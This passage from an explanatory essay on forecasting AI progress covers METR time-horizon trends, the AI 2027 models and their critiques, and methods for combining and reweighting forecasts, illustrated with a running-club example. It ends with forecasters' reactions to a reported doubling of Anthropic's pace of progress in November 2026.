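| Each doubling takes | Lifland's probability | Jurkovic's probability | To 1.5 months | To 10 years |
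|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same time (exponential) | 45% | 50% | 45 months | 73 months |
| 10% less (superexponential) | 45% | 40% | 29 months | 37 months |
| 10% more (subexponential) | 10% | 10% | 71 months | 168 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes 28 months longer if the doubling time is constant, but only 8 months longer under the 10% rule. Under that rule, as under the running club secretary's, the doubling times add up to a finite total. The total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the first doubling time, or 45 months, so the rule implies that the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029, whatever the threshold.

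The model then adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI systems than they release. It also assumes that progress speeds up as AI helps with research. In this model, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027. When the forecasters allowed for factors outside the models, his median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

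### Do skills carry over to longer tasks?

Lifland and Jurkovic argued that people need less extra skill to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. They reasoned, as in the later argument about Mythos, that skills in planning and correcting errors carry over to longer projects. They cautioned that this might not apply to AI systems, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

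AI 2027 elsewhere guesses that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. The 10% rule roughly matches this guess, since it makes the later step take about 60% as long as the earlier one.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the blogger and computational physicist titotal doubts that the skills carry over from short tasks to long ones. An amateur can do a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. AI systems may have a further disadvantage, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks.

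Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* also questions whether a system that can plan a month can plan a year. Its example is radiologists, who spend less time analysing images than doing other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues.

The main question is whether planning a year takes the same skill as planning a month, used more often, or a different skill. METR's tasks couldn't settle this, because until November 2026 none was longer than 30 hours. Even if the skills carry over, the effect could show up late in METR's data. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* points out that METR's tasks differ greatly from real work, so a system that can do a real week-long job might already have a measured horizon of several months.

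Another, more abstract argument for superexponential growth is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a constant doubling time never reaches. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* objects that some tasks are long because they have many steps, such as programming a video game with many levels instead of two. Something can go wrong at every step, however intelligent the system is.

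The authors of AI 2027 later answered with a thought experiment about a programmer who works 100 times faster than normal. In the time allowed for a task, this programmer can try it 100 times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^100

This is above 80% if p is at least 1.6%. The argument is good for tasks where success is easy to recognise. It fails if the objection is correct and p keeps falling as tasks get longer.

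### titotal's critique

The model applies the most obvious feedback, AI speeding up AI research, separately from the 10% rule and to all three kinds of growth, so even the "exponential" doublings get shorter in calendar time. At the start, AI makes progress in algorithms about 1.1 times as fast. By the time a superhuman coder arrives, the factor is 5.5 in Jurkovic's version and 8.5 in Lifland's. Algorithms account for half of overall progress and computing power for the rest.

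titotal calls the result "doubly squished", because each doubling is 10% shorter and then AI assistance shortens it again. Including two different causes isn't a mistake in itself. But the authors cited the faster doublings since 2024 as evidence for the 10% rule, and AI assistance may already explain some of that speed-up. If so, they counted the same evidence twice.

That evidence was thin anyway. METR's record had 11 data points, and a one-off gain or a new constant pace would explain the recent ones just as well. AI 2027 also argued that companies had begun to release models sooner after training, with the delay falling from seven months to about one, but this makes progress look faster than it was. If two models come out 24 months apart, the first seven months after training and the second only one month after, the company finished them 30 months apart. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

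titotal also showed how little the starting horizon matters. A system that could manage only one-nanosecond tasks in April 2025 would still reach an infinite horizon in January 2029. When a Reddit user ran the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, just getting back to 15 minutes would take over 13 years.

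Running the model backwards exposed another problem. For 2022, it implied that AI assistants had slowed algorithmic progress to about 0.6 times its speed without AI, whereas Jurkovic estimated that they had made it 3–30% faster.

Finally, titotal drew six curves that all arguably fit the record, without endorsing any of them:

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
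| AI 2027 model with Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant, at the pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant, at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The first two curves have since proved wrong. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of about three hours for Mythos, far below 1.5 months (250 working hours). However, the 10% rule alone doesn't reach 1.5 months until September 2027. The research speed-ups made that date more than a year earlier, so they are the part of the model that failed.

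The 10% rule has hardly been tested yet. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, it gives a horizon of 1 hour 55 minutes in April 2026, while a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 1 hour 35 minutes. That difference is smaller than the typical error of a single measurement, and the Mythos result was above both forecasts. For December 2027, the rule gives about 880 hours and the constant doubling time about 35 hours.

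### The reply and the corrections

The implausible value for 2022 came from a programming error. Lifland had meant the benefit from AI, which is the multiplier minus 1, to grow by a constant factor, but the code made the multiplier itself grow that way. Halfway between 1.1 and 8.5, the code gave √(1.1 · 8.5) = 3.06 instead of 1 + √(0.1 · 7.5) = 1.87. Overall progress at that point was therefore twice as fast as without AI, instead of 1.4 times as fast. Fixing the error made the median about nine months later.

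The 10% rule also fit the past better than a constant doubling time did. Projecting the rule backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon gives a horizon of two seconds in mid-2019, while a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives two seconds in late 2021. METR's estimate for GPT-3, from 2020, was about two seconds. The forecasters admitted that the good fit was partly luck, since they hadn't checked it before publishing.

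Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025. The largest change, which added 13 months, allowed for diminishing returns to research. He also treated the 10% as uncertain. He gave superexponential growth a 25% chance of applying from the start, and a chance of beginning later that rose as horizons got longer. titotal saw no justification for the delay, but one should expect a delay if planning skills matter mainly in long projects.

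All the corrections together moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid titotal and another critic $500 each.

They also conceded that a graph they had used to publicise the scenario didn't come from the model. Its caption described doublings that each take 15% less time than the one before, so all of them together would take 6.7 times as long as the first, instead of 10 times as long.

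The authors replied that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer doubling time. At a horizon of just under a second, ten doublings below 15 minutes, the same curve has a doubling time of 4.5/0.9^10, or about 13 months. This answers the objection about nanoseconds, but it means that the starting horizon and the starting doubling time can't be changed independently.

The main dispute remained. The forecasters agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence, but said they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45% because of the arguments about long tasks and infinite horizons. Lifland then estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the model. His estimates suggested that the formula shortens the doublings too much at short horizons compared with long ones. The forecasters kept the formula because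 they found no better one that was equally simple.

titotal also warned against basing life decisions on such a model. The forecasters replied that decisions such as whether to go to law school depend on some view of AI's future anyway, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That is reasonable, but the model's median moved by more than two years after corrections, so it gives little support for any particular year.

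### The December 2025 model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both of the original methods. Its main milestone for programming is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This milestone is easier to reach than a superhuman coder because the AI doesn't have to be 30 times as fast.

The new model makes the doublings depend on effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power that today's training methods would need to produce an equally capable system, so it grows when companies use more chips or find better algorithms. Each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before. Lifland's median for d was 0.92.

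If effective compute grew steadily, all future doublings together would take 1/(1 − 0.92) = 12.5 times as long as the first. With Lifland's first doubling time of 5.5 months, that is 69 months, compared with 45 in the original forecast. If companies add chips more slowly, however, the doublings can take longer in calendar time even though d is below 1, and if AI speeds up research, they take less time.

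With Lifland's median values and superexponential growth, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from estimating smaller research speed-ups before full automation. New estimates for the time horizon, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power needed for experiments each added about a year. Most of the change therefore came from correcting the model, not from slower progress in AI.

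The result still depended heavily on d. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote AI 2027, found that with a constant doubling time the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034, or in 2030 if the doubling time was four months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this sensitivity, noting that d alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

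### From time horizon to uplift

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, because METR had revised its tasks and newer models had come out. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. This change alone removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time.

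| Median date for an Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August dates, which assume that nothing except technical difficulty slows AI down. Lifland's 80% range still ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Halstead's median was January 2029. The next update followed on 10 November.

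By August the authors thought the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about whether the doublings would get shorter. In December Kokotajlo had asked whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those horizons are about 10 doublings apart, or 41 months at a constant four months per doubling. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring horizons because long tasks are so expensive to create and to time.

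The authors now preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

5 · log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months

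which ends in May 2028. The choice of threshold matters much less here. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only three and a half months.

But uplift is harder to measure than the time horizon. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, it rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first was the median among 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean from a different survey. After correcting for Mythos being unusually strong, Lifland and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because other researchers he trusts thought the growth was slower. The forecast date would be November 2027 with a doubling time of 3.5 months and early 2029 with one of seven months.

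The group also added a forecast based on revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three measures gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own values.

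## Combining several rules into one forecast

AI 2027 assigns a probability to each of several growth rules instead of choosing one. The running club could do the same, because its record is too short to show which rule is right.

Simple extrapolations often contradict one another, and no one kind is always right. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* gives two examples. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that rate it would exceed half of the US economy by 2035, which conflicts with the assumption that the economy will look much as it does now. In early 2020, the growth in Covid cases conflicted with the assumption that the number of lockdowns would stay the same. The growth trend was right about Covid, but the chapter's author guesses that it is wrong about Tesla.

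### Why an average can beat both forecasts

For next year, the treasurer's constant-pace rule gives a forecast of 400 club members, and adding the same acceleration again gives 450. The average is 425. If the club ends up with 420 members, the two forecasts miss by 20 and 30 in opposite directions, so the errors partly cancel and the average misses by only 5. If it ends up with 470, both forecasts are too low, by 70 and 20, and the average misses by 45, halfway between them.

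How often the average wins depends on the size of the errors and on how closely they move together. Suppose both forecasts are right on average, the better one has a typical error of 1, the other has a typical error of m, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The error variance of the average is

(1 + m² + 2ρm) / 4

This is less than 1, the variance of the better forecast, when

ρ < (3 − m²) / (2m)

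If two forecasts are equally good, their equal average is more accurate than either one whenever the correlation between their errors is below 1. If the second forecast's errors are 1.5 times as large as the first's, the correlation must be below 0.25 for the average to be more accurate than the first forecast alone. If they are more than 1.73 times as large, the average helps only if the two forecasts' errors tend to go in opposite directions.

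### The evidence since 1969

Modern research on combining forecasts began with Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the result could have a lower mean squared error than either set. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) summarises the method as first correcting any average bias, then starting with equal weights, and later giving more weight to the forecasts with smaller errors.

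Twenty years later, Clemen (1989) reviewed the research in *Combining forecasts*, which has a bibliography of over 200 items, and called the results "virtually unanimous" in favour of combining. In *Combining Forecasts*, Armstrong (2001) found that across 30 comparisons, an equally weighted average had about 12.5% less error than the typical single forecast, with reductions ranging from 3% to 24%. Sometimes the average beat even the best single forecast. For example, when managers of performing-arts events forecast attendance, their error was 34.8% and a statistical model's was 31.2%, while the average of the two forecasts had an error of 28.9%.

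The M4 competition gave similar results on a much larger scale. According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that the winner, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning, was 9.4% more accurate than the simple combination used as a benchmark. So a simple average can be beaten. But the organisers supplied 100,000 series, and the second-placed method used an algorithm to learn its weights, while someone forecasting a single trend from a dozen readings has too little data to do the same.

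Combining helps most when the forecasts rely on different information. Armstrong describes a study of company earnings in which averaging an analyst's forecast with an extrapolation reduced the error by 5.2%, compared with 0.6% for averaging two sets of analysts' forecasts and 2.1% for averaging two extrapolations. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2014) report much larger reductions for six elections in *Combining forecasts*, between 16% and 59%. The gains were greatest when the combined forecasts used different methods and different data.

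This limits the club, since all of its rules use the same few membership counts. A forecast based on how many runners have asked for a trial session would probably improve the combination more than a fifth formula using those counts. A clearly bad rule should also be left out. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note in their review, *Forecast combinations*, that including inaccurate forecasts makes the combination worse.

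Equal weights often produce more accurate combined forecasts than weights based on past errors, although in theory they should do worse. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that a forecaster has to estimate the better weights from limited data, and the errors in those estimates reduce accuracy more than the weights improve it. Past accuracy can also be a poor guide to future accuracy. Armstrong cites a comparison of 12 American forecasting services in which those that did best in 1971 tended to do worse in 1972. He advises using equal weights unless there is strong evidence for others, and even then moving only about halfway from equal weights toward the weights the evidence supports.

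### Four rules for one milestone

Suppose the club will need a larger clubhouse when it has 600 members, 300 more than it has now. The earlier calculations gave four estimates of when it will reach that size. The committee gives the constant pace the most weight because one change of pace is weak evidence for further acceleration. It gives the halving rule the least weight.

| Rule | Weight | 600 members after | Chance of having 600 by then |
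|---|---|---|---|
| Time halves with each unit | 15% | 10.5 months | 15% |
| Pace rises by a fixed factor per year | 25% | 19 months | 40% |
| Pace rises by a fixed amount per year | 20% | 24 months | 60% |
| Constant pace | 40% | 36 months | 100% |

The median is 24 months, the first date by which the chance reaches 50%. The mean is

0.15 · 10.5 + 0.25 · 19 + 0.2 · 24 + 0.4 · 36 = 25.5 months

The most likely date is 36 months. All three are correct summaries of the same table, and which one is the best forecast depends on how errors are penalized. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the mean is best if the penalty is the squared error, and the median if it is the absolute error. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a statistician who knew the exact process and always forecast the mean had an average absolute error of 0.97. A pessimist who forecast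 0.05 every day did slightly better, with 0.96. Forecasting the median would have reduced the statistician's error to 0.86.

For dates, the mean has another weakness, because a few very late answers can pull it far from the median. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that asked experts to choose the year, up to 5000, when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. In one group the median answer was 2048 and the mean was 2092. If the club's committee gave even a 1% probability to an S-curve that levels off below 600 members, the mean time to reach 600 would be infinite, while the median would still be 24 months.

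### A date or an amount of progress

The committee could also ask how many members to expect after 24 months. The constant pace gives 2 more units, the fixed yearly amount gives 3, and the fixed yearly factor gives 4.2. The halving rule gives no finite answer unless a minimum time per unit is set. A minimum of one month gives 16.5 units, and a minimum of one day gives about 374.

The next table varies the weight on the halving rule and keeps the other three weights in the same proportion to one another. The last two columns show the expected gain, which is the weighted average of the four forecasts.

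| Weight on halving | Median date | Mean date | Units in 24 months, one-month minimum | Units in 24 months, one-day minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 months | 28.2 months | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 24 months | 27.3 months | 3.6 | 21 |
| 15% | 24 months | 25.5 months | 4.9 | 59 |
| 25% | 24 months | 23.8 months | 6.3 | 96 |

The median date doesn't move until the halving rule's weight reaches about 29%, then jumps to 19 months. With some uncertainty around each rule's date, the median would move gradually, but still not far. The expected gain depends mostly on the halving rule, which accounts for 96% of it at a weight of 15% and a minimum of one day. The committee would then expect 5,900 new members in two years, even though it puts the chance of fewer than 500 at 85%.

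Even the milder version is misleading when converted into a date. With a one-month minimum and the original weights, expected progress passes three units after 17 months, but the chance of having 600 members by then is 15%. A committee that wants to know when to move should therefore use the dates. Expected progress is the right measure only when the benefit or harm grows in proportion to the number of units, and in that case the minimum time matters far more than the median date.

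In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues combined their AI forecasting methods based on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue into a weighted mixture, giving uplift the most weight. A mixture keeps each method's range of dates instead of averaging them into one date, so readers can still see how likely the early dates are.

### Changing the weights as results arrive

To learn which rule is doing best, the committee should write down each rule's prediction before the results come in. For the next six months, the four rules predict 50, 63, 71 and 100 new members. Recruitment varies by chance, so the committee assumes that actual numbers typically differ from the correct rule's forecast by 15.

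Suppose 70 people join. The likelihood of a rule measures how well it predicted this. For errors that follow a bell curve, it is proportional to

e^(−(miss)² / (2 · 15²))

The constant-pace rule missed by 20, so its likelihood is e^(−400/450) = 0.41. Each rule's new weight is its old weight times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products (about 0.61) so that the new weights add up to 100%.

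| Rule | Old weight | Forecast | Likelihood | Old weight × likelihood | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pace | 40% | 50 | 0.41 | 0.164 | 27% |
| Fixed amount per year | 20% | 63 | 0.90 | 0.179 | 29% |
| Fixed factor per year | 25% | 71 | 1.00 | 0.249 | 41% |
| Time halves | 15% | 100 | 0.14 | 0.020 | 3% |

After six months of data, the median is still 24 months from the original starting date. But with a one-day minimum, the expected gain over two years falls from 59 units to 16.

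The weights depend heavily on the assumed noise. If recruitment typically varied by 30 members instead of 15, the halving rule would keep a weight of 11%. One new measurement of the time horizon usually shifts the weights even less. Over six months, a rule with a constant doubling time of 3.6 months predicts 1.67 doublings, while a rule that makes each doubling 10% shorter predicts 1.94. If the measurement had a typical error of 0.6 doublings, a result that exactly matched the second rule would raise that rule's weight only from 50% to 53%, even if the starting value were exact.

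Reweighting also compares the rules only with one another. If 150 people joined, all four forecasts would be far too low, but the halving rule would get more than 99.9% of the weight because its forecast was the closest. The committee should suspect a cause that none of the rules covers, such as another club closing, and keep some weight for "none of these". Brendan Halstead made a similar allowance in the August update. The AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

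Lifland and colleagues also tested AI 2027 by comparing its published predictions with what happened. They found that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures they used and how they combined them. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This method adjusts the speed of one scenario instead of reweighting several, so it can't show whether the forecast has the wrong shape.

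### Planning when one error costs more

The club has to sign a lease before it reaches 600 members. Each month the new clubhouse is ready too soon costs a month's rent, and each month it is late costs k times as much in hired halls and lost members.

Let F be the chance that the club reaches 600 before the planned date. Postponing the lease by a month saves one month's rent with probability 1 − F and costs k months' rent with probability F. Waiting is worthwhile until the two balance:

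k · F = 1 − F, so F = 1/(1 + k)

If both errors cost the same, k is 1 and F is 50%, so the club should plan for the median, 24 months. If being late costs four times as much, F is 20%. With the original weights, the chance of having 600 members passes 20% at 19 months. Working out the average cost for each possible date, in months of rent, confirms this:

| Clubhouse ready after | Average cost, k = 1 | Average cost, k = 4 |
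|---|---|---|
| 10.5 months | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 19 months | 9.1 | **12.9** |
| 24 months | **8.1** | 17.9 |
| 36 months | 10.5 | 41.9 |

At k = 9, the club would have to plan for 10.5 months with the original weights but 19 months after the reweighting. So the weight on the fastest rule matters when the stakes are high, even though it hardly affects the median.

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes the same calculation for electricity grid operators deciding how much reserve to hold. The calculation assumes that costs rise in proportion to the error. If being even a day late would ruin the club, the committee should instead use the table to compare the costs of each date, with the real losses filled in.

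The 19 months is a planning date, not a forecast. The committee still thinks there is a 60% chance that the club will have fewer than 600 members by then. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals* distinguishes a forecast, which predicts what will happen, from a plan, which responds to that prediction. Businesses often blur the two. In a survey of sales forecasting that Armstrong cites, 70.4% of respondents said they preferred to forecast too low. If the secretary announced 19 months as the forecast, a cautious landlord might add another safety margin and prepare for 10.5 months. The secretary should give the landlord the 24-month median, the 19-month planning date and the value of k that accounts for the difference.

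## How forecasters handled the doubled pace reported in November 2026

Anthropic's recent record looks much like the running club's. At its old pace, the company needed about two years to gain 29 points on its internal capability index, but it gained the latest 29 points in one year. METR published this finding on 5 November 2026. Within three weeks, forecasters had used it to project future progress, applying several of the rules that fit the club's two intervals.

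### METR's assessment

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, doing work equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models.

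The public part of the evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with scores for unreleased models as well as released ones. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the slopes on METR's chart as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 in several ways:

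| Estimate | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, central estimate | 1.9 |
| AECI, 95% interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The lower figure would also fit a possibility Todd raised about Mythos in April, that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

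METR guessed that AI was causing about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain it. But AI still couldn't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

The result depends partly on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at the released ones could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos and a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this also fits the full data quite well. Part of last year's gain would then be a one-off, and the pace to extend would be about 24 points a year instead of 29.

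The rules from earlier sections give these forecasts for the year to October 2027, if the last 29 points took 12 months and the 29 before them about 24:

| Rule | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Old pace returns | 15 |
| Recent pace fades (damped, f = 0.8) | 23 |
| Recent pace continues | 29 |
| Pace rises by a fixed amount per year | 39 |
| Pace rises by a fixed factor per year | 47 |
| Time halves with each equal gain | unbounded |

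### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Cotra begins by separating software from hardware. Effective compute is the product of training computation and what Anthropic has called compute multipliers, the gains from better algorithms and architectures, so doublings in either one add to the total. Suppose software and training computation each used to add one doubling a year. If the total rises from two doublings to four while training computation still adds one, software has to add three, which is three times its earlier pace. If software used to supply two thirds of the progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.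 Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, which in a Cobb-Douglas function means that research effort grows with the square root of labour. A software speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore requires labour to grow by a factor of between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9.

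Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Suppose that each doubling of labour, or of computing power for experiments, adds half a doubling to total research effort. Suppose also that both used to double every year, so effort doubled every year too, and that this was just enough to keep software improving steadily. At three times the software pace, effort has to double three times a year. Computing power still supplies half a doubling, so labour has to supply the other two and a half, which requires labour to double five times a year. Hiring provides one of those five doublings, and AI has to provide the other four. In this example, the uplift from AI must double every three months just to keep the pace where it is.

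Anthropic has been progressing faster for several months, so Cotra estimates the present uplift at perhaps tenfold, with a wide margin either way. Staff reported about twelvefold in informal polls. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day outside. A staff ten times as large would achieve less, because ten people do not get ten times as much done as one.

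The result depends strongly on METR's estimate. The table applies the first two steps to different speed-ups:

| Overall speed-up | Labour uplift if software supplied half of earlier progress | If it supplied two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 2.8 | 21 | 14 |

These figures explain why the assessment surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, which requires a labour uplift of at most 2.6. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold uplift very unlikely at that time. A 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone implies that Anthropic has now passed a fourfold uplift. The news was less surprising to anyone who had read the company's own documents. Mowshowitz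 points out that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks earlier, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra then writes that if feedback between AI and AI research compounds the speed-up, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The running club secretary's rule, a time-scaled forecast with q at 0.5, gives the same date. If the latest 29 points took half as long as the 29 before them, the next 29 would take six months, then three months, then six weeks. All future gains together would take 12 months. Superintelligence would require enough progress, not an infinite index, and the first three of these gains equal about six years of progress at the old pace.

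The date is very sensitive to the measured speed-up. If the pace rose m-fold, each equal gain takes 1/m as long as the last, so q is 1/m. Putting this and a last interval of 12 months into the formula for all later gains, qT/(1 − q), gives

12 / (m − 1) months

| Speed-up (m) | All later gains take | End date, counting from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 120 months | October 2036 |
| 1.4 | 30 months | April 2029 |
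| 1.63 | 19 months | May 2028 |
| 1.9 | 13 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 12 months | October 2027 |
| 2.8 | 7 months | May 2027 |

Every speed-up in the table lies within the range of METR's estimates, yet the end dates are more than nine years apart. The forecast of "within a year" therefore holds only if the measured speed-up is about 2 and the shortening factor stays constant.

Two observations could hardly establish that the factor is constant, and Cotra's own third step suggests one way it could change. If the uplift stayed at 10, the doubled pace would not last long, let alone double again. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April and 12 in October, which is one doubling every 3.8 months. In the example above, that is slightly too slow to hold the pace constant, and a forecaster who compounds the speed-up needs the uplift to grow faster than a constant pace requires. The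 polls are too informal to settle whether the uplift is growing fast enough, and the example's growth rates are only illustrative.

The rule would also fail if every gain took at least as long as a large training run, because the rule's third step lasts only six weeks. If part of last year's gain was a one-off jump at Mythos, the measured factor of 2 overstates the speedup that can compound.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

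On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). AI reaches this level roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is harder to reach than the Automated Coder in the group's earlier forecasts, which replaces only the programmers.

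In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change.

The group used several methods:

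| What the method extends | Forecast date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste, at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extra research uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Feedback model with a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | February 2027 |

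Research taste here means skill at choosing which experiments to run. The first method, a constant-pace forecast, gives July with fixed inputs and September with uncertain ones. Although the labour forecast allows exponential growth, it gives a later date than the constant-pace forecast because it extends a different quantity towards a different threshold. The forecasters think uplift may grow faster than exponentially, but also that staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

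The second method also gives two dates, because forecasters don't know how much AI was already helping a year ago. If the staff's reports are accurate, the date is December. If AI gave no meaningful help back then, the whole speed-up has come in the past year, so uplift per point is rising faster and the date moves to July.

Forecasts from automation levels depend on the scale used to measure them, as forecasts from the shirt-folding robot's success rate did. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) says Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Adding another 25 percentage points every six months gives 100% in early 2028. But a share that starts slowly and can't exceed 100% may follow an S-curve, on which the odds grow by the same factor every six months. If February's share is taken as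 1%, the odds rose about 35-fold by August, and another 35-fold rise would take the share to 92% by February 2027. The group's date of late 2027 lies between these two dates. Claude could also lead a task without replacing every person involved in it.

### Why 1.7 looked almost impossible in August

The group estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's figures give about the same number, because 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, and adding that to 1 makes 1.72. A speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in August the group had found progress running slower than the scenario.

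Even Kokotajlo's August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The probability was low because his August inputs were a coding uplift of 2, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months. By Cotra's method, with software supplying half of progress, a 1.7-fold speed-up needs an uplift of 5.8. On Kokotajlo's trend, coding uplift would have reached that level in July 2027, about eight months after METR's report. Since coding is only part of research, research as a whole would have reached it later still.

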